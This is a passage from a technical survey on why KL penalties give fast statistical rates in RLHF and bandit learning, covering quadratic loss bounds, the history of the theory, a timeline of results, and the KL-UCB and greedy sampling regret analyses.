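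The extra caution is a drawback when the model needs to change a lot. Suppose a model finds the correct solution to a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Training it to give that solution every time produces a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 500. With a reward of 1 for success, the gain in reward exceeds the KL penalty at any β below about 0.14, but it exceeds the chi-squared penalty only if β is below 0.002.

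## Why the penalty makes small reward errors cheap

A learner chooses its policy by treating an estimate r̂ of the reward, based on a limited number of noisy ratings or comparisons, as if it were correct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the resulting loss can be about as large as the error in the estimate. Under the KL penalty, once the error is small compared with β, the loss is proportional to the square of the error, which is the source of the fast rates. The derivation below treats a single prompt, and averaging over prompts extends it to many. "Loss" means suboptimality on the penalised objective J, except in comparisons with learning without a penalty.

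### From an error in the reward to a loss

The starting point is the identity that came out of the derivation of the Gibbs policy,

J(π_β) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π_β),

which holds for every policy π. The earlier three-answer example provides a check. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives answer C with probability 0.912, so a policy that always answers C has a divergence of log(1/0.912), or 0.092, from the optimum. The identity puts its loss at 0.009, which is the gap between the two values, 0.71 and 0.70.

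Now suppose the learner plays the Gibbs policy of its estimate, π̂(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(r̂(a)/β). Write δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) for the error on each response. Then

π̂(a) ∝ π_β(a)·exp(δ(a)/β),

so the learned policy is the best policy with each probability reweighted by the error on that response. Both policies are softmax distributions, which means that they exponentiate a list of numbers, called logits, and normalise the result. Here the logits are log π_ref(a) plus the reward divided by β. The two policies share a reference, so their logits differ only by δ(a)/β.

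A standard inequality says that the KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most half the square of the largest difference between their logits. If no response's reward is wrong by more than e, the logits differ by at most e/β, and

J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ β · ½ · (e/β)² = e²/(2β).

Without the penalty, the learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If two actions differ in true reward by just under 2e, errors of size e in opposite directions can give the worse action the higher estimate, and the learner then loses almost 2e. Halving the error therefore halves the worst loss, whereas with the penalty it divides the bound by four.

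Averaging n ratings of an action leaves an error of order 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n with the penalty and as 1/√n without it. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 100 ratings per action leaves a typical error of 0.05. The resulting loss is at most 0.00125 with the penalty at β = 1, but up to 0.1 without it. With 10,000 ratings per action, these figures fall to 0.0000125 and 0.01. Keeping the loss to at most ε with the penalty requires an error of at most √(2βε), which takes on the order of 1/(βε) ratings per action, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty.

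### Why the error is squared

The Gibbs policy changes gradually with its reward estimate. An error of size e in the estimate shifts a share of probability of order e/β from some responses to others. At the optimum, such shifts don't change J to first order, because otherwise a shift in the opposite direction would improve it. The loss per unit of probability moved therefore starts at zero and rises to about e, so the total loss is of order e²/β. Without the penalty, the objective is linear in the policy and the best policy puts all the probability on one response, so a tiny error can move all of it to another.

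The same idea gives a short proof of the softmax inequality and a more informative formula. For t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the Gibbs policy for the reward r̂ − tδ, so that π_t moves from π̂ at t = 0 to π_β at t = 1. The function g(t) = β·KL(π̂‖π_t) is zero at t = 0, and its slope there is zero too, because a divergence cannot be negative. Its second derivative is the variance of δ under π_t, divided by β. Taylor's theorem then says that, for some t between 0 and 1,

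J(π_β) − J(π̂) = Var_{π_t}(δ) / (2β).

A quantity that always lies between −e and e has a variance of at most e², which gives back the bound e²/(2β).

Because the formula contains a variance, an error that is the same for every response to a prompt causes no loss. This matters for RLHF, where comparisons leave such a constant undetermined. Errors on improbable responses also cause little loss. Ji and colleagues use this when they study a uniform reference over K actions with a strong penalty. Any good policy then gives each action a probability of about 1/K, so an error of Δ in one action's reward causes a loss of only about Δ²/(βK).

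The variance is also easier to control than e. Nobody can guarantee a small error on every possible response of a language model, but fitting a reward model by least squares controls the average squared error on responses like those in the data. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved a bound of this form, looser than the formula above by a factor of two, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). They used it to derive the first 1/ε guarantee for penalised contextual bandits.

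The older argument starts from the fact that π̂ is the best policy for the estimated reward, so its loss is at most E_π̂[δ] − E_{π_β}[δ], the difference between the average errors under the two policies. Earlier proofs bounded each average separately by the typical size of the error, which gave a 1/√n bound. But the two policies are nearly the same, so the averages nearly cancel. Their difference equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is quadratic in the error, and bounding the averages separately loses this quadratic dependence.

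### Two actions with their rewards swapped

Take two actions, a uniform reference, and true rewards that differ by Δ. Suppose the learner's estimates swap the two rewards. The best policy gives the better action probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β)), and the learner gives that probability to the worse action instead. Both policies are equally far from the reference, so their penalties cancel and the loss is entirely lost reward. It equals Δ times the difference in how often the two policies choose the better action:

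loss = Δ · tanh(Δ/(2β)).

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. For small gaps, the loss is therefore about Δ²/(2β). The general bound gives the same value when e = Δ, so it is tight.

| Penalty | Loss at Δ = 0.1 | Loss at Δ = 0.05 | Loss at Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.00125 | 0.00005 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0462 | 0.0122 | 0.0005 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.1000 | 0.0493 | 0.0046 |
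| None | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the penalised loss by a factor of four, while the unpenalised loss only halves. At β = 0.01, the penalised and unpenalised losses are almost the same for these gaps, so the advantage disappears. It returns when the gap is smaller. Reducing the gap fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.01, cuts the penalised loss at β = 0.01 nearly elevenfold.

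The top row also shows that mistakes cause small losses partly because the penalty leaves less to gain from choosing well. With β = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the best policy chooses the better action only 52.5% of the time. A learner that ignored its data and played the uniform reference would lose just 0.00125, a quarter of the loss from the swap.

### The two regimes

The loss can never exceed 2e, however weak the penalty, because changing every reward by at most e changes the value of any policy by at most e. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, a 2026 paper, derives both a quadratic bound and a linear cap of this kind from one identity. Together they give

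loss ≤ min( e²/(2β), 2e ).

The quadratic term is smaller when e is below 4β. Up to constants, the fast rate holds when the target loss ε is below β, and the slow rate holds when ε is above β.

Liu shows that a learner cannot avoid the slow regime by being more cautious than the one in the example, which trusted its estimates completely. Suppose that one of the two actions is better by Δ, but the learner cannot tell which from the data. Whatever probability q it gives the first action, its losses in the two possible cases add up to at least 2β·log cosh(Δ/(2β)), and the best choice is q = ½. Averaged over the two cases, the loss is then about Δ²/(8β) when Δ is much smaller than β and about Δ/2 when Δ is much larger. Hedging lowers the loss by a constant factor, but the loss still changes from quadratic to linear in Δ as Δ grows.

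With n ratings of each action, no method can reliably detect a gap Δ much smaller than 1/√n. Substituting Δ = 1/√n into the two expressions gives losses of order 1/(βn) and 1/√n, which are equal when n is about 1/β² and the loss is about β. Lower bounds for bandits have the same two regimes.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the fast rate therefore begins after roughly 100 ratings per action at β = 0.1, 10,000 at β = 0.01, and a million at β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1. A reward model generalises across responses, so these exact counts do not apply to language models, but the number of ratings needed still grows with 1/β². The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs a first stage of order D²/β² samples, where D measures how well the reference policy's responses determine the reward everywhere else.

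Simulations show both regimes. Liu simulated a choice between two actions at four penalty strengths, with sample sizes n from a hundred to thirty million, and recorded the loss at the least favourable gap. The loss fell as 1/√n until n reached a value proportional to 1/β², then as 1/n. After rescaling, the four curves coincided. Ji and colleagues ran an online learner for a million rounds on bandits with four actions. Without a penalty, worst-case regret grew as √T. With β between 0.002 and 0.2, the growth slowed over the rounds, and it slowed more at larger β.

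These are worst cases, which use the hardest gap for the amount of data. When one action is clearly better, the variance formula predicts a much smaller loss. For two actions chosen with probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance of the error is p(1 − p) times the squared error in the estimated gap. At β = 0.01 and a gap of Δ = 0.1, p(1 − p) is about 0.00005, so the loss is close to zero once the estimates are accurate to well within β. Liu confirmed in simulation that the loss falls exponentially as the gap grows relative to β.

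When the penalty is very strong, the reference policy is already close to optimal on J. It is the Gibbs policy of an estimate that gives every response the same reward, so the variance formula applies to it too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most ¼, so the reference policy's loss on J is at most 1/(8β) before the learner has seen any data. At β = 10, that is 0.0125. A guarantee is therefore interesting only if it bounds the loss below this level, and a small loss on J does not by itself imply a high expected reward.

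### Every action stays in play

The penalty has a second effect, which concerns the data a learner collects. Let rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(r̂(a)/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does its average under the reference, which is the normalising constant. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π̂(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(1/β)

for every action and every estimate, however wrong. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make this property the basis of their analysis. They contrast it with ordinary bandits, where the candidate optimal policies are deterministic and the ratio between two of them can be infinite.

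This property protects a learner against unlucky early observations. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while another always gives 0.5. An unpenalised learner that tries each action once, then always chooses the one with the higher estimate, has a 40% chance of seeing the better action give 0. If so, it never tries that action again and loses 0.1 per round on average. With the penalty, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a learner with the same estimates still chooses the better action 38% of the time. It therefore keeps exploring without a separate exploration rule, and new observations soon correct the estimate.

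This protection fades quickly as the penalty weakens. In the same example, the unlucky learner returns to the better action about once in 150 rounds at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 the probability is about 2 × 10⁻²² per round, so the learner effectively never returns. The general factor exp(1/β) is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Halving β squares this factor, while the constant in the quadratic bound only doubles.

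Actual ratios are often far from the limit. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes answer C about 18 times as likely as the reference policy does, and answer A about 1/160 as likely. Another version of the property has a bound that doesn't worsen as β shrinks. If every reward error is below β, the probabilities that the learned and optimal policies assign to any response differ by a factor of at most exp(2), about 7.4. This condition is harder to meet when β is small.

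### Which guarantees use which effect

The variance formula averages the squared error under π_t, an intermediate policy that the learner never plays. A guarantee must relate that average to data the learner has, and the methods in later sections do this in different ways.

An optimistic learner adds a bonus to its estimates, so δ is never negative. The in-between policies then put less weight on large overestimates than the learned policy does, so their average squared error is at most the average under the learned policy, which is also the policy an online learner draws its data from. Ji and colleagues bound regret on J by 1/β times the sum of these squared errors. An action that the learner has tried N times has a squared error of order 1/N, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows only logarithmically. Unsquared errors, of order 1/√N, would add up to order √T. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026)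 also uses squared confidence widths to obtain logarithmic regret at a fixed penalty strength.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from its reward estimates so that δ is never positive, which reverses the argument. The upper bound is now the average squared error under the optimal policy, so a fixed dataset only has to cover the actions that policy takes. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, use this method to prove both the fast and the slow rate for J. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), Hao, Jiang and Qiu extend the argument to problems with many steps, where the loss is at most 1/β times the sum of the squared errors over the steps.

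In a game, a mistake about the opponent's policy acts like an error in the player's own reward, because it changes what each action is worth. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) applies the softmax inequality to this error. It obtains a 1/n rate for the penalised game from a fixed dataset with no margin, provided the data cover each player's deviations from equilibrium. These game results, like those for optimism and pessimism, rely on the quadratic effect, and none requires the factor exp(1/β).

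Zhao and colleagues combine the quadratic effect with the milder form of the ratio bound. They first sample from the reference until the reward error is below β everywhere. The resulting policy is within a constant factor of every relevant policy, so a second stage of order 1/(βε) samples from that policy is enough for a loss of order ε on J.

Greedy sampling, which uses neither bonus nor margin, relies fully on both effects. The sign of δ is unknown, so Wu and colleagues use the ratio bound to replace the in-between policy with the reference. The method avoids computing confidence bounds, which is often computationally demanding, but their guarantees contain a factor exponential in 1/β. Consistent with this, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) finds that the randomness of the reference provides enough exploration by itself when the penalty is strong, and that adding deliberate exploration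 can give a sharper regret bound as the penalty weakens.

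## Why theory was slow to find the faster rate

The squared-error argument needs little more than Taylor's theorem, and Todorov had published the Gibbs formula by 2006. Yet in November 2024 Zhao and colleagues still called the statistical difference between penalised and unpenalised learning "largely under-explored". Several authors say explicitly what earlier analyses left out, but other causes can only be inferred from what those analyses measured.

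### Policies scored without their penalty

Before RLHF, theorists mostly treated the KL penalty as part of the algorithm and plain reward as the goal. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) showed that several popular methods, including trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, are versions of mirror descent, which penalises each new solution for its distance from the previous one. TRPO's reference is the previous policy, so the penalty falls to zero once the policy stops changing, and an exact version of the method converges to the policy with the highest plain reward. It was therefore natural to judge such methods by plain reward.

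Later work kept this measure. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) built a general framework for tracking how an error in one round of an algorithm affects later rounds. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) stated that "only little is understood theoretically about why KL regularization helps", and gave one reason. Penalising each policy for leaving the previous one has the same effect as averaging the value estimates from earlier rounds, which cancels some of the noise.

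Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, worked out how much data this averaging saves. Their learner queries a simulator of an MDP with X states, A actions and effective horizon H. For small enough ε, it comes within ε of the best plain reward after about H³XA/ε² samples. Q-learning, a standard method with no penalty, needs about H times as many even to estimate the action values. So by 2022 the penalty had a proven statistical benefit, but it improved only the dependence on H and not the dependence on ε. To simplify the analysis, Kozuno and colleagues let their KL and entropy weights shrink to zero in a fixed ratio. This keeps the averaging, but the policy no longer responds gradually to its estimates, which is the source of the fast rate.

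Ji and colleagues name these three papers when they explain why the older analyses stayed at 1/ε². A better proof would not have helped. With a uniform reference over A actions, the Gibbs policy's expected reward is within β·log A of the best possible, so a learner that wants to come within ε of the best plain reward needs β to be about ε/log A. The fast rate 1/(βε) then becomes log A/ε², which is the slow rate again. With four actions and ε = 0.01, for example, β is about 0.007 and 1/(βε) is about 14,000, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε². Liu makes the same argument for MDPs.

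The bound that Kozuno and colleagues proved also matches the lower bound for plain reward, up to logarithmic factors. Theorists usually consider a question closed when the upper and lower bounds match, so the result may have made further work on KL regularisation seem unnecessary. This is an inference, but it fits the dates, since the fast rates for RLHF came later, from researchers who had started to study a different objective.

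### Iterations counted instead of observations

A penalty can have two benefits that are easy to confuse. The computational benefit is less work to find the best policy when the rewards and transitions are known, and the statistical benefit is fewer observations to learn about the problem when they are unknown. In the three-answer example, someone who knows the three rewards needs no data, but an algorithm that adjusts the policy gradually would still take some number of steps to find the best one.

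*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves a computational benefit of entropy regularisation, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The paper assumes exact policy evaluation, meaning that the algorithm receives the true value of its current policy after every update. The gap to the penalised optimum then shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, and faster still near the optimum. Kozuno and colleagues report a similar speed-up for their method, where the entropy term makes the error after K iterations fall as α^K, for some α below 1, instead of as 1/K. If α were ½, cutting the error from 1 to 0.001 would take about ten iterations instead of a thousand.

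These iteration counts don't include the data that each evaluation needs. Estimating every value to within 0.001 by averaging noisy ratings takes on the order of a million ratings per action. Ten iterations with fresh data therefore take ten million per action, and the total still grows as 1/ε² apart from a logarithmic factor. The 2020 paper also proves that its algorithm is stable when evaluation is inexact. That proof limits the harm a given error can do, but it doesn't establish how many observations are needed to make the error small.

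The literature on games had the same gap. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the computational benefits of KL regularisation as "well understood" when the players have full information, but the gains in sample efficiency as "poorly understood". This is because the analyses that show an advantage "assume access to the ground-truth payoff function".

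Even with enough data, learning can be computationally hard, because a language model has too many possible responses for a learner to compare them all. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that β helps make the computation tractable in much the same way as the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

### The new objective with the old proofs

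RLHF gave theorists a reason to study the penalised objective J for its own sake, because the reference is now a model that developers want to preserve. The first theorists to analyse learning from comparisons still ignored the penalty and sought the highest reward. In 2024, papers led by Wei Xiong, Tengyang Xie and Chenlu Ye adopted the penalised objective, but their guarantees still had the slow rate.

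Zhao and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that this line of work had borrowed its techniques from ordinary bandits, causing it to "neglect the power of reverse-KL-regularization". In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the earlier techniques "simply discard the KL divergence in the target". The older proofs are valid for J, but they bound the errors under the learned and optimal policies separately, so they give the same rate as they would without a penalty.

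This was partly self-criticism. Ye is an author of both papers by Zhao and colleagues, and Xiong is an author of the second. They were already working with the right objective in early 2024, which suggests that they lacked a proof technique.

### Fast rates that came early

Ji and colleagues date the first fast rate on the penalised objective to 2023. At least two older results complicate that date.

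In *Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Fontaine, Berthet and Perchet (2018) considered an online advertiser who does not want to stray far from a handcrafted policy that works well. They added a penalty, with KL divergence from the trusted policy as one of their main examples, and measured the learner's performance on the penalised objective. After they grouped similar contexts into bins, the error due to noisy observations fell as log²T/T over T rounds, although the grouping added its own error. They warned that the constant in this bound can become very large, because it contains the fourth power of the inverse distance between the optimal policy and the nearest policy that gives some action zero probability. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, that factor alone is above 10¹⁶.

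*Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) is an optimisation paper, but it also proves that a number of observations growing as 1/(βε) is enough for an MDP with a strongly convex regulariser, such as a KL penalty towards a fixed policy. Zhao and colleagues set this result aside in 2024 because it assumes value estimates with bounded error for every action, so the learner never has to decide which actions are worth trying. This assumption is restrictive, but the result does bound the amount of data needed for the penalised objective, and Liu includes it in a comparison of fast rates for MDPs.

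In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) studied how to explore an MDP without rewards. They proved that a learner can make its path as unpredictable as possible with data growing as 1/ε. They then adapted the method to MDPs with rewards and an entropy penalty, where the data needed grows as 1/(βε). They presented this as the first evidence in reinforcement learning that regularisation could have a statistical advantage for exploration.

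RLHF researchers could easily overlook the result because it concerned exploration without rewards. The bound was also very large. For S states, A actions and H steps, it grows as H⁸S⁴A/ε, while a simpler method in the same paper has a leading term of H³SA/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/(H⁵S³), which is 10⁻⁸ for ten states and ten steps. In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues said they were the first to show the power of KL regularisation theoretically. Three months later, in their next paper, they called the work of Tiapkin and colleagues a "notable exception" to the lack of theory.

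All three early papers scored policies on the regularised objective, and in each the regulariser was part of the learner's goal. This suggests that theorists overlooked the fast rate mainly because they saw the penalty as a means to higher reward. That explanation isn't stated directly in any of the papers, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the RLHF papers of early 2024 used the regularised objective and still missed the rate. Mathematical difficulty explains less of the delay, at least for a single agent, because optimisation theorists had long known that strong convexity can improve the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε, and Lan's paper applies that distinction to reinforcement learning. Games posed additional technical problems.

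### Timeline

Each of these bounds concerns a penalised objective.

- October 2018: Fontaine and colleagues prove a fast rate for the estimation error in bandits with a penalty towards a trusted policy.
- January 2021: Lan proves a 1/ε rate for MDPs, without addressing exploration.
- March 2023: Tiapkin and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for MDPs that the learner has to explore.
- November 2024: Zhao and colleagues prove a 1/ε rate for contextual bandits and RLHF when the reference policy covers the responses well.
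- February 2025: Zhao and colleagues remove the coverage condition and prove logarithmic regret for bandits and MDPs.
- October 2025: Nayak and colleagues prove the first logarithmic regret bounds for games, in the two-player zero-sum case.
- March 2026: Ji and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret for multi-armed bandits, which have no contexts.
- April 2026: Zhang and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for one-step zero-sum games from a fixed dataset of n observations.
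- May 2026: Ji and colleagues study the optimal sample complexity of bandits with a fixed dataset and prove both fast and slow rates.
- May 2026: *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to zero-sum games with many steps.
- May 2026: *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) moves beyond zero-sum games, on whose structure the earlier fast rates relied.
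- May 2026: *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate for a penalty that uses the opposite direction of KL.
- October 2026: *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* proves the first 1/ε rates for Q-learning from a fixed dataset.
- November 2026: Liu proves the first lower bound for MDPs that depends on β, and a matching upper bound for learners with a simulator.

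### How far "understudied" still holds

As of the end of 2026, the existence of the fast rate is no longer understudied. Nine of these fourteen results date from October 2025 or later, and the simplest cases are nearly settled. For multi-armed bandits with a fairly strong penalty, Ji and colleagues' upper and lower regret bounds differ by about one factor of log T. Liu's bounds for MDPs with a simulator match up to logarithmic factors, except when ε is large.

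The statistical benefits of KL regularisation are still understudied in settings that look more like language-model training. When a learner has to explore an MDP or rely on a fixed dataset, the known data requirements grow faster with the horizon than in Liu's setting. Liu's comparison lists no β-dependent lower bound that would show whether this faster growth is necessary. Ji and colleagues likewise list no matching lower bound for learners that use a general class of reward functions, which is how theorists represent a reward model. Research on general-sum games with a fixed dataset has barely begun.

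There is even less experimental evidence. The simulations by Liu and by Ji and colleagues use only very small problems. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues instead cite as evidence two language models, a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and DeepSeek-R1, which improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far less than deep reinforcement learning traditionally needs. But both models had already been extensively pretrained, which could explain the difference by itself, and the comparison does not vary the penalty. The fast rate is an especially doubtful explanation for R1 because its penalty was so weak.

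## Learning by trial with one agent: optimism and greedy sampling

Early bad luck can lead an online learner to abandon a good action. The standard remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the learner knows little about. With a KL penalty, optimism reduces regret from order √T to a power of log T. Greedy sampling, which uses no bonus, can match this when the penalty is strong. All regret bounds below are for the penalised objective J.

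### KL-UCB step by step

Zhao and colleagues introduced the optimistic algorithm KL-UCB in their 2025 paper. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Ji and colleagues simplified it for the multi-armed bandit, where the learner chooses among K actions and there are no prompts. The true average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and single observations are noisy. Each round has five steps:

1. For each action a, average the rewards observed so far. Let N(a) be the number of times the learner has tried a.
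2. Compute the bonus b(a) = √(2·log(TK/p)/N(a)), where p is a small failure probability chosen in advance. For an untried action, use N(a) = 1.
3. Add the bonus to the average and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. Call this raised estimate r̂(a).
4. Form the Gibbs policy of the raised estimate, π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(r̂(a)/β).
5. Sample one action from this policy, observe its reward, and update that action's average and count.

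Ordinary UCB algorithms differ at the fourth step, where they choose the action with the highest raised estimate. The bonus is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − 2p, no raised estimate falls below the true reward in any round.

With K = 10, T = 10⁶ and p = 0.01, the bonus is about 6.4/√N(a), which is 0.64 after 100 tries and 0.064 after 10,000. An action whose observed rewards average 0.5 therefore keeps the maximum estimate of 1 until the learner has tried it about 166 times. The Gibbs policy equals the reference policy while every estimate is 1, so the learner starts at the reference policy and departs from it only as evidence accumulates.

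### Why the regret grows only logarithmically

Because the raised estimates are never too low, the quadratic bound for optimistic learners applies. Zhao and colleagues proved it in this form: the loss in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error of r̂ under the policy π_t that the learner plays. Each error is at most twice the bonus, so its square is at most 4b² = 8·log(TK/p)/N(a), and

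Regret(T) ≤ (8·log(TK/p)/β) · Σ_t E_{π_t}[1/N_t(a)].

If we group the terms of this sum by the action the learner played, the terms for each action add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. As before, this grows only logarithmically, so all K actions together contribute at most about K·log T. If a learner divides a million rounds evenly among ten actions, the total is about 121. Without the squares, it would be about 6,300.

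This argument has a gap, because the bound averages 1/N over the actions the policy might have chosen, whereas the count uses the actions it did choose. The two agree on average, which is enough to bound expected regret. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, the usual inequality (Azuma–Hoeffding) only limits their difference to about √T, which would cancel the improvement. Ji and colleagues instead use Freedman's inequality, which gives a tighter limit when the variance is small. Here the total variance is at most X, the sum they want to bound. X is therefore at most about K·log T + √X, so it is at most of order K·log T. Because X is random, they apply the inequality separately for limits on X of 2, 4, 8 and so on, a technique called peeling.

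The resulting regret bound is of order K·log²T/β. One logarithm comes from the sum and the other from the bonus, which must be large enough for every action in every round. The original analysis by Zhao and colleagues gives K²·log²T/β when applied to K separate actions, so its bound is ten times larger when there are ten actions.

### How close the bandit bounds are to the best possible

Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have worst-case regret much below this. Their proof uses a problem with a uniform reference policy. Half of the actions each have a reward of ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, with the sign unknown, and the other half have a reward of ½. After t rounds, the learner has tried a typical action t/K times, so it cannot determine the sign if Δ is about √(K/t). Each wrong sign adds about Δ²/(βK) to the regret per round. The number of actions with uncertain signs is proportional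 to K, so the total regret per round is about Δ²/β, or K/(βt). Summing over T rounds gives K·log T/β.

The usual hard bandit problem has one good action hidden among many. Under a strong penalty, this problem gives a lower bound of only about 1/β, because the optimal policy gives the hidden action a probability of about 1/K and missing it does little harm. Making the rewards of half the actions uncertain restores the factor of K. A further difficulty is that Δ shrinks as t grows, but the rewards cannot change during a run. Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing the unknown rewards uniformly from an interval, so one distribution of problems is hard at every stage.

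The older proof gives an upper bound of order √(KT·log T) at any β, including when the penalty is very weak. Once β falls below about √(K/T), the lower bound is √(KT), up to a factor of log K, so the problem is about as hard as an ordinary bandit.

The table below gives the bounds for K = 10 and T = 10⁶, without their constant factors. The last column uses the full form of the lower bound, which counts only the rounds after t = K/β².

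| β | Fast upper bound, K·log²T/β | Slow rate, √(KT) | Lower bound, K·log(Tβ²/K)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 3,160 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 | 3,160 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 191,000 | 3,160 | 2,300 |

Without the logarithms, the fast and slow rates cross at β = √(K/T), or about 0.003. But log²T is 191 here, so the fast bound falls below √(KT), about 3,160, only when β is above about 0.6. The logarithms matter less in longer runs. At β = 1 and T = 10⁸, the fast bound is about 3,400 and √(KT) is about 31,600.

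The constants in the proof also matter: with p = 0.01 and β = 1, they make the fast bound about 190,000 for a million rounds. A learner that ignored its data and always played the reference policy would have a regret of at most T/(8β), or 125,000. The fast bound is smaller than T/(8β) only after about 1.6 million rounds. It establishes how regret grows, but it poorly predicts the regret of a particular run.

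In the four-action simulations mentioned earlier, Ji and colleagues therefore tested how fast regret grows. They gave the actions rewards of Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, ran KL-UCB for many values of Δ, and took the largest regret across those values at each point in the run. The growth slowed least at their smallest β, 0.002, which equals √(K/T) for four actions and a million rounds.

They also tracked the learned policy on a bandit with five random rewards. At β = 0.5, the policy approached the penalised optimum and stayed close to the uniform reference. As they lowered β to 0.02, it moved towards always choosing the best action.

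### Reward models and the eluder dimension

In a K-armed bandit, a reward observed for one action carries no information about the others, which would make learning infeasible for a language model. Zhao and colleagues let the learner generalise by giving it a class of M candidate reward functions, one of which they assume is correct.

For a general class, KL-UCB replaces the averages with the candidate that has the smallest squared error on past observations. The bonus depends on how much the candidates can still disagree about a response a to a prompt x:

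U(x, a)² = max over R₁, R₂ of (R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a))² / (λ + Σ_i (R₁(x_i, a_i) − R₂(x_i, a_i))²).

The sum runs over the past prompts and responses, and λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two candidates agree on all the past data but disagree about the new response. The bonus is U multiplied by a factor of order √log(MT), capped at 1. The algorithm computes the bonus by comparing only candidates that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

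The eluder dimension, d, is the largest total of min(1, U²) that any sequence of prompts and responses can produce over T rounds. It measures how often, and by how much, models in the class that agree on past data can still disagree on new data. An earlier definition counted these disagreements without weighing their size. For K separate actions, U² is at most 1/N(a), so d is about K·log T, by the same sum as before. If the reward is a linear function of k known features, d is about k·log T, however many responses there are.

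Zhao and colleagues prove that the regret of KL-UCB is of order d·log(MT)/β. It also finds a policy with suboptimality ε after about d·log M/(βε) samples. Unlike their 2024 result, neither bound requires the reference policy to cover the good responses well.

The eluder dimension d can be very large even when log M is small. Suppose that one of a million possible responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and that there is one candidate function for each possibility. Then log M is about 14, but d is about a million, because each failed attempt rules out only one candidate.

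This example also shows that d can greatly overstate the difficulty of the penalised problem. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response only 2.7 times its reference probability, or 2.7 in a million. A learner that never found the good response and always played the reference policy would have a regret of about 0.7 over a million rounds. A bound proportional to d is useless here because the learner has almost nothing to gain from exploring.

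The bonus is also hard to compute. For each response, the algorithm must search for the two plausible reward functions whose scores for it differ most, and the Gibbs policy needs a bonus for every response. This is practical for linear models but not for a neural network that scores text.

### Greedy sampling

In greedy sampling, the learner fits a reward function to its data and plays the Gibbs policy of that estimate, without the optimism bonus. It then adds the new observation to its data and fits again. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that this method has logarithmic regret.

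The proof depends on the earlier ratio bound. Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference, so any two are within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. Data from one policy are therefore informative about all the others, with a loss of at most that factor.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores*, from September 2026, uses this property to remove the eluder dimension from the bound. Its proof has four steps:

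1. The loss in round t is at most S_t/β, where S_t is the average squared error of the current estimate under a policy in between the learned and optimal ones.
2. Least-squares fitting keeps the estimate accurate on past data. Its expected squared errors under the policies of all earlier rounds add up to at most 72·log(2MT³/p).
3. The in-between policy gives each response at most e^(2/β) times the probability that any earlier policy gave it. S_t is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average of those past errors, which is of order e^(2/β)·log(MT)/t.
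4. Adding 1/t over the rounds gives a factor of log T.

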